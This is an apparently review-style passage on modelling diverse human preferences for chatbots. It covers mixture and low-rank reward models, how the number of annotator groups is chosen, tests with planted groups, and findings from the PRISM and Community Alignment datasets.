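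The choice of K has ethical consequences under such a rule, because the rule protects groups regardless of size. If K is too small, the model merges Ben's group into Ana's. If K is too large, EM may turn a handful of careless annotators into a group, and the chatbot will then have to satisfy that group as much as any other.

Shen and colleagues also assume K groups, but the groups' weights depend on the prompt:

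P(A preferred to B) = Σₖ wₖ(prompt) · P(A preferred to B | k)

A neural network learns the weights wₖ together with the reward models. The researchers fit everything by gradient descent instead of EM, with a penalty that discourages any one group from dominating. The model doesn't record who made a comparison, so it groups comparisons rather than people. Someone who wants plain facts about a medicine and jokes in a birthday poem can count towards one group for the first prompt and another for the second. That seems realistic, but it also means a group need not correspond to any set of people. In a later stage, the network learns from a small number of labelled examples to adjust the weights to a user's instructions.

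Other designs have no groups at all. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, assume that each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses and prefers whichever response is closer to it. The ideal point is a blend of K prototypes:

ideal point of person i = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢₖpₖ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, as in archetypal analysis. Suppose the prototypes are at 2 and 9 on a ten-point scale of bluntness. A person who is 70% the first and 30% the second has an ideal of 4.1, so they prefer a reply at 5 to a reply at 2. A model that put this person entirely in the first group would predict the opposite. To add a new user, the developer keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only that user's weights. Chen and colleagues call this "mixture modeling", but it isn't a mixture model in the sense used here, because nobody has to belong to a single prototype.

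LoRe and PReF, two methods from 2025, are low-rank reward models. Person i's score for a response is a weighted sum of the shared reward functions R₁ to R_B:

rᵢ(response) = wᵢ₁R₁(response) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(response)

The weights are continuous, so two people can differ by any amount.

A model should make different predictions for a user who belongs to an unknown group than for one who is a blend of groups. Suppose a new user is equally likely to be an Ana or a Ben. A mixture model predicts a 50% chance that the user picks the blunt reply. If they do, the chance that they pick it in the next comparison rises to 79%. For someone known to be an even blend of Ana and Ben, the two scores cancel out, so the chance stays at 50% however many times they pick the blunt reply.

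| Design | What the model assumes | Discrete groups? | What the designer sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Each person belongs to one group | Yes | Number of groups |
| Shen and colleagues | Each comparison comes from one group, with odds that depend on the prompt | Yes | Number of groups |
| Chen and colleagues | Each person is a blend of prototypes | No | Number of prototypes |
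| LoRe and PReF | Each person has weights on shared reward functions | No | Number of functions |

In every row, the designer normally picks the number of groups before training, so a reported "K = 2" is usually an assumption rather than a finding.

### Two groups with opposite instructions

Chakraborty and colleagues created their annotators by giving the language model GPT-4 an instruction about what to prefer. They used three pairs of opposed groups:

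- responses that a primary school pupil could easily understand, or responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand
- concise responses, or very informative ones
- friendly and funny responses, or unfriendly ones

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The researchers mixed the 60 training users from one pair of groups, set K to 2 and ran EM. After four rounds, EM had sorted every user into the correct group. The other two pairs gave similar results.

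A single reward model for everyone, trained on equal numbers of "pupil" and "PhD" users, predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. With ten "pupil" users for every "PhD" user, its accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A chatbot trained on this model beat the original chatbot in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's standard and 45% judged by the minority's. The chatbot trained to help the worst-off group won 57.5% and 60%, respectively.

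This is good evidence that the method can protect a minority whose wishes are opposite to the majority's. But it is an easy test of whether EM can find groups, because everyone in a group had the same instruction and the two instructions were close to opposites. Suppose each annotator makes ten comparisons and we know both groups' preferences exactly. If one group picks the blunt reply 88% of the time and the other 12%, we would put only about 0.2% of annotators in the wrong group. If the rates are 60% and 40%, we would misplace about 27%. Groups of real people who share most of their values are likely to be closer to the second case.

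### Four criteria and twelve personas

Li and colleagues set a harder task, with more groups and only one ranking available at a time. Their first dataset, UltraFeedback, contains four responses to each prompt, scored on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They treated each criterion as a group and kept only cases where the criteria produced different rankings. The second, PERSONA, contains pairwise choices by simulated people. They took 12 profiles from it, which combine two age ranges, two sexes and four races. They set K to the number of groups in the data, 4 or 12, and measured how many test rankings each method put in the right group.

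| Method | UltraFeedback (4 groups) | PERSONA (12 groups) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Three mixtures of Bradley–Terry models | 26.6% to 27.2% | 18.3% to 19.6% |

The Bradley–Terry mixtures, which include the methods of Chakraborty and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, hardly did better than chance. A mixture model's groups have no names, so the researchers matched them to the true groups in whatever way gave the highest accuracy. With this matching, random labels would score about 28% on UltraFeedback and 17% on PERSONA, by a rough calculation.

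The method sorted every user correctly in Chakraborty and colleagues' study but failed in Li and colleagues' study, most likely because the first grouped users, each with a set of choices, while the second grouped single rankings. The identifiability proofs show that pairwise comparisons that aren't linked by user may not determine the groups at all.

Li and colleagues try to get round this by lengthening the rankings. Their software generates extra responses, up to 30 per prompt for PERSONA, and places them all below the ones the annotator ranked. Longer rankings can identify more groups in theory, and on PERSONA the accuracy of the predicted choices rose from 60% with 12 responses per prompt to 76% with 26. But the annotators never ranked the added responses, and the software puts them last for every group, so they can't add information about which group made the choice. They may make training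 more stable, or help the model use clues in the wording of the responses. The improvement therefore doesn't show that developers can make up for missing data about annotators by generating text.

The PERSONA test does include a rare check on K:

| K | Accuracy of predicted choices |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 65.2% |
| 8 | 69.6% |
| 12 (the planted number) | 76.4% |
| 16 | 76.7% |

Accuracy levels off at the true number of profiles, which is encouraging because statistical fit in the European value surveys showed no plateau up to 20 clusters. The check is coarse, though, because the researchers tried only four group counts, one of which was correct. A low-rank model would also be worth testing, since the 12 profiles combine only three characteristics and a few continuous weights might describe them about as well as 12 groups do.

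### Ten reward models, two main patterns

Shen and colleagues also ran tests in which the hidden groups were criteria instead of people. In HelpSteer2, annotators had rated responses on five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity. The researchers turned each attribute's ratings into comparisons, pooled the comparisons without attribute labels, and trained five reward models on the pooled data. They did the same with RPR, a dataset with nine attributes, and trained ten reward models.

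Using the best of the ten models for each attribute in RPR gave an average accuracy of 92%, compared with 66% for a single reward model. This comparison favors the mixture, because the best models were selected on the same data used to report accuracy. When the network set the weights from a description of what the user wanted, accuracy was 82%. On HelpSteer2, accuracy rose only from 76% to 78%. The gain was about one percentage point when the researchers trained on preference-700K, a large general collection of comparisons not built from separate attributes, and tested on RPR.

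The ten RPR models did not match the nine attributes one to one. Six scored above 70% on creativity, storytelling and linguistic creativity, but below 40% on clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy. Three did the reverse, scoring over 90% on clarity, rigour and accuracy and at most 35% on the creative attributes. The last was in between. The five HelpSteer2 models also formed two sets, with three better at predicting helpfulness and two better at predicting complexity and verbosity. The method therefore recovered real structure, but the ten RPR models differed mainly along a single dimension from factual to creative, so counting them would overstate the number of distinct profiles.

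Accuracy didn't reveal the right K either. Too few models hurt performance, while extra ones did little harm because the network gave them low weights. Shen and colleagues suggest merging models whose predictions are highly correlated. This would remove duplicates, but the designer would then have to choose a correlation threshold.

### Two hundred personas and no planted groups

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) simulated a population without building groups into it. They used "digital twins", descriptions of real Americans based on their answers to about 500 survey questions. For 200 of these twins, they asked GPT-4o-mini how likely the person would be to prefer one response to another, across 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a separate list of 2,880 weights to each twin, so the simulated population had 200 different reward functions.

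The paper tried to recover the population's average weights, and measured error as the angle between the estimated and true averages, where 0° is a perfect match in direction and 90° means the two are unrelated. A standard single reward model was off by 63° and disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs. The paper's own method, the sign estimator, also fits a single model but scores it on whether it predicts each choice, regardless of how confident the prediction is. It reduced the angle to 41° and the disagreement to 8%.

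For comparison, Aouad and colleagues ran the hard version of EM and averaged the resulting reward models, weighted by group size. With K = 2, this beat the standard single model, but results were worse with K = 3 and K = 5 than with K = 2. The sign estimator did best, although it doesn't use information about who made each choice.

The population in this experiment had 200 individuals and no groups, so the best K was not the number of groups in the population. Aouad and colleagues suggest that dividing the users left too little data for each model, or that EM got stuck in a poor solution. Their setup makes the first explanation plausible. They sampled 4,000 users with five choices each, which gives a single model about seven choices per weight. With five equal groups, each model would have about 1.4. With ten times as much data, five groups might well have worked better than two.

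The personas also disagreed less than one might expect. On a randomly chosen prompt, two personas' chances of preferring a given response differed by an average of 10 percentage points. This could be because most people want much the same from a helpful assistant, or because one language model simulated all 200 personas.

### The missing control

Planting groups is a sensible way to test software, because there is little reason to trust a method's other findings if it can't find groups that the experimenter put there. But success only shows that the method works when groups exist, not that human annotators form them. The studies with planted groups don't report the opposite test, in which the experimenter simulates people who vary smoothly and checks whether the method still produces convincing groups.

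EM would almost certainly fail that test. Suppose annotators' chances of picking the blunt reply are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and each makes 100 comparisons. With K = 2, EM fits one group that picks the blunt reply about 75% of the time and another that picks it about 25% of the time. EM would give someone who picked it 55 times a more than 99.99% chance of belonging to the 75% group, even though that group describes them badly. Someone who picked it 45 times would have the same chance of belonging to the 25% group. More comparisons per person would push these probabilities even closer to 0% or 100%.

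Low-rank models are useful for testing whether annotators form separate camps or a continuum, because they allow for either. If the weights can be negative, one shared reward function is enough to represent both Ana and Ben, with a weight of 1 for Ana and −1 for Ben. A developer could fit such a model to many annotators and plot their weights. Two camps would show up as two separate peaks, while a continuum would fill the space between them. Each annotator would need to answer many questions, because with few answers the error in each estimated weight could easily hide a gap between the camps.

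## What datasets of real human feedback reveal

Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, record real people's choices between AI responses and who made each one, so researchers can use them to look for groups of people who choose similarly. In both, knowing who made a choice has so far hardly helped researchers predict it. They have had more success grouping people by their political opinions and their ratings of toxic language.

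### Who answered, and what they compared

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific. Each person answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from an AI model, then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 language models replied to each opening message in about 50 words, and the person rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". For the rest of the conversation, the top-rated model gave two replies at a time, which tended to be more alike than the opening ones.

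PRISM links each judgment to the person who made it, but participants wrote their own messages, so no two people judged the same responses. Analysts therefore can't use ordinary latent class analysis, because they can't match answers across people as they could with a questionnaire.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies. One surveyed 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The other produced Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. The annotators picked the best of four responses, sometimes to a prompt they had written and sometimes to one that other annotators also saw.

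| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People judging the same responses | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

A comparison in these datasets can involve more than two responses. Picking one response out of four gives three pairs, each matching the chosen response with a rejected one, so a typical Community Alignment annotator supplies about 200 pairs.

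### Responses that lean the same way

Zhang and colleagues used their survey to check whether AI responses differ enough to reveal people's values. For most of its 60 everyday prompts, they prepared four responses. Three differed along one of the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map; for example, one might be traditional, one balanced and one secular-rational. The fourth was a language model's default reply. Each person saw 20 prompts. A person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices, leaving out the default replies. In the example, a traditional response counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1.

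The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used another model to place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions.

People's own scores were spread across all four quadrants in every country, with a single peak near the balanced point. This is unusually direct evidence about how people choose when AI responses do differ in values, and it counts against two sharply opposed camps. It is less informative about milder differences, because each person made only about seven choices on each dimension. Even if everyone had picked at random among the three prepared responses, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so two equal camps averaging 0.4 and 0.6 would blur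 into one peak. This noise also exaggerates how much people differ, and some of the people outside the models' range may be there by chance.

The sameness of the models matters because a comparison only reveals a value on which the two responses differ. Suppose, as in the Bradley–Terry model, that a person's choice depends on weighted features of the responses:

log-odds of preferring A to B = w₁ · (x₁(A) − x₁(B)) + w₂ · (x₂(A) − x₂(B)) + …

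Here x₁(A) is how strongly response A expresses the first feature, and w₁ is how much the person cares about it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both replies are secular, the difference in religious content is zero, and the weight on it drops out of the formula. A devout person and an atheist who otherwise agree will then make the same choices, however many such pairs they see.

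The researchers sampled sets of four responses from each model in the usual way. On average across models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional response, and 30% contained one expressing survival values. Making the sampling more random did not reliably raise these percentages. At the 15% rate, a PRISM participant with the median six conversations would see a traditional option in about one of their six opening sets. PRISM's rate could be higher because its prompts are more about values than the everyday prompts used here.

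To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. They used this method for three of the four opening responses in Community Alignment. If 60% applied there too, the median annotator would see a traditional option about 16 times.

They also tested whether a chatbot could learn a value from PRISM's responses if the annotator cared about nothing else. To simulate such an annotator, a language model relabelled the data, always choosing, for example, the more traditional response. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original responses barely moved the chatbot towards that value. With the more diverse responses, the fine-tuned chatbots beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that PRISM's responses limit what developers can teach a chatbot, but weaker evidence that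 they prevent analysts from detecting groups, because an analyst might still recognise a traditional annotator from many small differences between responses.

### Six reward functions from simulated choices

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tested PReF, their low-rank reward model, on PRISM's prompts. PReF predicted choices better as the number of shared reward functions rose to six, but improved little after that. This could suggest that people differ along about six dimensions.

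But hardly any of the choices came from PRISM's participants. The method needs many people to judge the same responses, so the researchers used language models to simulate the participants until every prompt had 50 judgements. The figure of six may therefore describe variety as simulated by a language model. The figure also depends on the amount of data, because each new user supplied only 40 answers, and estimating more weights from them makes each estimate less reliable.

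Shenfeld and colleagues ran a test with 28 volunteers. They estimated each person's weights from 15 choices, then showed them 15 more pairs, each with one standard GPT-4o response and one tailored to those weights. People preferred the tailored response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. That is encouraging for personalisation, but the volunteers did not compare their tailored responses with ones tailored to somebody else. The result could therefore reflect a preference most of them shared, such as for more detail than GPT-4o gives by default.

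### No reliable gain from individual preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, made the missing comparison with real choices. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a part of their own:

score for person u = Σₖ (w̄ₖ + δᵤₖ) · Rₖ(response)

The Rₖ are shared reward functions, w̄ₖ is the population's weight on function k, and δᵤₖ is how far person u's weight differs from it. Setting every δ to zero gives everyone the same reward model. If people's preferences differ in ways the model can learn, this should make its predictions worse.

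The individual terms made almost no difference to accuracy. For 200 annotators from Community Alignment, they changed it by −0.0007, or about six choices in a test set of 9,010 pairs, with a spread of 0.0019 across runs. The result was similar with anything from 1 to 20 reward functions. The individual terms also didn't help when the researchers removed the penalty that keeps them small, or when they looked only at people with at least 250 pairs.

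The model was also tested on 60 people who were not in its training data. The shared weights alone predicted 66.6% of their choices. Adding individual terms lowered this to 65.4% when the terms were learned from five pairs per person, and to 66.1% when they were learned from 50.

If each group's reward function is a weighted sum of the shared functions, people in the same group will have the same δ. The model can therefore represent groups without sorting people into them, and its predictions should have improved if there were a few large camps with strongly opposed preferences. A mixture model might still find smaller or less strongly opposed groups by pooling their members' answers.

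A null result could also mean that the method doesn't work, so Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences in the data to see whether it would recover them. In one test, 60 artificial personas with different tastes judged the same responses. In another, the researchers altered the numerical representations of PRISM's responses so that two groups of users had opposite preferences, with 15 pairs per person.

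| Data | Accuracy with one reward model for everyone | Accuracy with each person's own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial personas | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, two planted groups | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
| Community Alignment, real choices | 67% | 67% |

The method can clearly find individual differences, but the planted ones were very strong. Each response is represented by 4,096 numbers, and the weakest planted signal was half the size of a typical overall difference between two responses. Along a random direction, the difference would typically be only 1/64 of its overall size, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. The weakest planted signal was therefore about 32 times larger than the typical difference along a random direction. A real value probably stands out more than a random direction does, but perhaps by much less than a factor of 32.

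Eldagla and colleagues say their results don't rule out individual preferences. Their Community Alignment sample contained only 200 people, all using English, which leaves out most of the cultural variety the dataset was designed to capture. PRISM had much less data per person, with a median of 15 test pairs. Every test used representations from the same existing reward model. That model learned to score responses for people in general, so it may have discarded distinctions that matter only to certain people.

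The similarity of standard AI responses can't be the full explanation, since Community Alignment's opening responses were meant to express diverse values. Perhaps people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. The shared preferences that the model learned from Community Alignment were related to confidence, helpfulness, fluency and formatting, but had no detectable relation to a concept labelled "values". These labels are rough, because the measured concepts changed when a different language model wrote the examples defining them.

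### The error behind LoRe's accuracy

LoRe, another low-rank reward model, had seemed to predict individual choices much better. Eldagla and colleagues examined its released code and found that it stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the model with extra brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could identify the preferred response from this difference in punctuation, without learning anything about preferences.

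The test data contained the same clue, so testing on new pairs did not expose the problem. After the researchers formatted both responses in the same way, accuracy on new pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model that LoRe builds on. They attribute the higher published accuracy to this bug, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers.

Because of the error, all of LoRe's reward functions had converged on the one direction that detected the punctuation, so comparing different numbers of functions to choose how many to use would not have shown anything about how people differ. With corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of new ones, which means it had mostly memorised the training data.

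### Personalised models on contested choices

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, used different methods and reached a compatible result. They collected choices by 723 PRISM users and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. To make personalisation matter, they kept only users who had compared at least five pairs of responses and focused on choices that several AI judges disagreed about.

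An ordinary reward model, trained on many people's choices without personalisation, predicted 62% to 64% of the PRISM choices, depending on the size of the underlying language model. Three earlier personalised methods, including Chen and colleagues' prototype model, predicted 54% to 58%. The comparison somewhat favours the ordinary model because it could also learn from people who gave too few answers for personalisation. But when Ryan and colleagues added descriptions of individual users to the ordinary model, any improvement was within the margin of error.

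SynthesizeMe found some information about individuals. The method has a language model read a person's past choices and write a short description of what they like. With the largest model, 56% of the descriptions matched what the same person had said they wanted from an AI, compared with about 46% that matched what a randomly chosen person had said. However, the descriptions may partly reflect the topics people raised as well as the responses they chose.

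Ryan and colleagues also sorted the descriptions of Chatbot Arena users into 13 clusters. The cluster sizes add up to 581, but there were only 131 users, so the clusters are not separate groups of people. Most concern the style of a response, such as "Structured Information" and "Clear and Concise". Only one, "Social & Environmental Concerns", with eight descriptions, is clearly about social values. Even if chatbot users form groups, those groups may have little to do with the value profiles that survey researchers study.

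### Clusters described in words

Sorensen and colleagues had more success in grouping people. In their method, one language model uses some of a person's ratings to write a profile of them, and another uses the profile to predict the rest. To form clusters, they started with 100 of these profiles and searched for the set of two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned the most suitable profile in the set. This resembles k-means, with a written description in place of a cluster's centre.

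A description's success is measured by how much it reduces the prediction error, compared with knowing nothing about the person. Each percentage below gives that reduction as a share of the reduction achieved by showing the model the person's own past ratings.

| Dataset | Raters | What they rated | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DICES | 160 people | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | Two clusters keep 60% |
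| OpinionQA | About 10,000 Americans | Answers to 77 opinion questions | Two clusters keep 51% |
| Hate speech | 864 people | Online comments | Clusters keep at least 20% |
| ValuePrism | About 4,500 values, rights and duties | Moral judgements | Clusters keep at least 20% |

Grouping worked less well on the last two datasets. In one of them, ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues treated each value, right or duty as a separate rater, rather than each person. The weaker grouping there shows that moral principles are varied, but it isn't evidence about how many kinds of people there are.

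The strong results for two clusters are not evidence of two types, because cutting a bell curve in half also captures 64% of its variance, although variance and predictive information are different measures. The two DICES clusters look like such a cut. One has a "high tolerance for offensive language" and the other reacts strongly to negativity, so they seem to describe how easily people are offended, which is closer to elevation than to a pattern of priorities. With four clusters, some differences in approach appeared, such as whether context and intent matter.

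The OpinionQA clusters are better candidates for value profiles because they separate people with different political outlooks. One cluster consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method did not use anyone's ideology as an input.

Sorensen and colleagues also applied the method to PRISM, using about 8,000 choices, but the results were too noisy for firm conclusions. The clusters again seemed to reflect style, with some people liking simplicity and others preferring nuanced, comprehensive answers.

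### Why opinion questions may reveal more

An opinion question usually isolates one issue, and survey researchers tend to choose issues that divide people. Two chatbot responses differ in many ways at once, including accuracy, length and tone, and people broadly agree about several of these, so their choices between responses can hide differences in their values.

Suppose everyone thinks reply A is better written than reply B, which raises A's score by 1. The replies also differ slightly in values, which raises A's score by another 0.25 for one camp and lowers it by 0.25 for the other. The first camp then chooses A 78% of the time and the second 68%. If the camps are equally large, an analyst who knew these rates would still put about 30% of people in the wrong camp after 20 such comparisons. A direct question about values might produce a score of 2 for one camp and −2 for the other, so that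 88% of the first and 12% of the second say yes. With three questions like that, the analyst would misplace only about 4% of people.

In opinion surveys, many people also answer the same questions, which makes it easier to see which answers go together. PRISM has no such overlap in its prompts, and Community Alignment has it only for some. But a cluster that predicts political opinions doesn't necessarily predict what people want from a chatbot. For example, liberals and conservatives may disagree about taxes but want the same help with a spreadsheet.

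### How researchers set K in practice

Two teams that grouped annotators in 2026 had to choose the number of groups, K, for a practical purpose. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) grouped people who label tweets as sexist or not, in order to train one AI model for each group. It used k-means with values of K from 2 to 20 on 348 annotators of English tweets and 390 of Spanish ones.

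The silhouette score was highest at three clusters for the English annotators, but for the Spanish annotators it was clearly highest at two (0.465, compared with 0.349 for three and 0.355 for four). Mohammadi and colleagues still chose three for Spanish, because two would have put people who called 7% of tweets sexist in the same cluster as people who called 89% sexist, and because three matched the English design. These are sensible reasons for wanting three AI models, but they don't show that there are three kinds of Spanish-language annotator.

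The clusters in both languages differ mainly in how often people said yes. In English, the average rates were 22%, 44% and 64%, and the middle cluster was by far the largest, with 224 people. Dividing a smooth, single-peaked distribution into low, middle and high groups would produce much the same clusters. The method could hardly have found anything closer to a value profile, because it described each person with three numbers: how often they said yes, how often they agreed with the majority, and a measure of balance that Mohammadi and colleagues note can be calculated from the first.

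In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied sentiment, emotion and hate speech labels in 40 datasets covering 18 languages. They set K to the smallest number of annotators who labelled any one item, preferring an odd number so that the clusters could vote without ties. They did not search for the K that best fit the data. Whenever they had to group annotators, this rule gave three clusters, except in one dataset where it gave five. It gave three clusters both for the four people who labelled sentiment in Yorùbá and for the 82 who labelled emotions in English.

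Modelling clusters of annotators often worked better than modelling each annotator separately. When the models voted on a label, the clustered version scored higher on 11 of the 15 datasets where the comparison was possible. Belay and colleagues say this is partly because some annotators labelled too few items to train a good model of their own. Pooling labels could therefore help even if the clusters did not correspond to distinct perspectives.

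### What demographics predict

Mohammadi and colleagues found no significant association between their English clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. They also cite their earlier estimate that demographics explain only about 8% of the variance in sexism labels. If value profiles did follow demographics, developers could group people without studying their choices.

In most of Sorensen and colleagues' data, knowing all of a person's recorded demographics barely improved predictions. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics predicted answers even better than the written profiles did. This is not very surprising, because the demographics included political affiliation, which is close to an opinion itself. In DICES, the four clusters were spread almost evenly across demographic groups.

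Past choices also tend to predict people's chatbot preferences better than demographics do, but this depends on the model making the prediction. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, the largest language model correctly predicted 58% of choices when it saw examples of a person's earlier choices and 54% when it saw their demographics. The smallest model did better with demographics (55%) than with earlier choices (52%).

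### Questionnaires and comparisons from the same people

Few, if any, studies seem to have asked the same people to complete a standard values questionnaire and compare AI responses. Without such a study, researchers can't tell whether someone's value profile predicts which responses they prefer.

Before their conversations, PRISM participants described their values in their own words and rated how important various qualities were in an AI model. Nearly everyone wanted it to be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed more about whether it should reflect their values, and those ratings roughly followed a bell curve around 54 out of 100, with no sign of two camps. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these stated priorities and the reasons people later gave for choosing a response. This may be partly because most of the later ratings were close to the top of the scale,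 which leaves little variation to predict.

Two other studies gave people a full values questionnaire but didn't ask them to compare AI responses. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and chatted casually with a language model, so researchers could study how well it inferred their values. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Americans completed a 40-item version and then made choices in about 110 realistic scenarios, balanced across Schwartz's ten values. Researchers could easily adapt the second design by replacing the scenarios with pairs of equally good AI responses that differ in one value at a time. They could then see whether people who put tradition first on the questionnaire also prefer more traditional responses.
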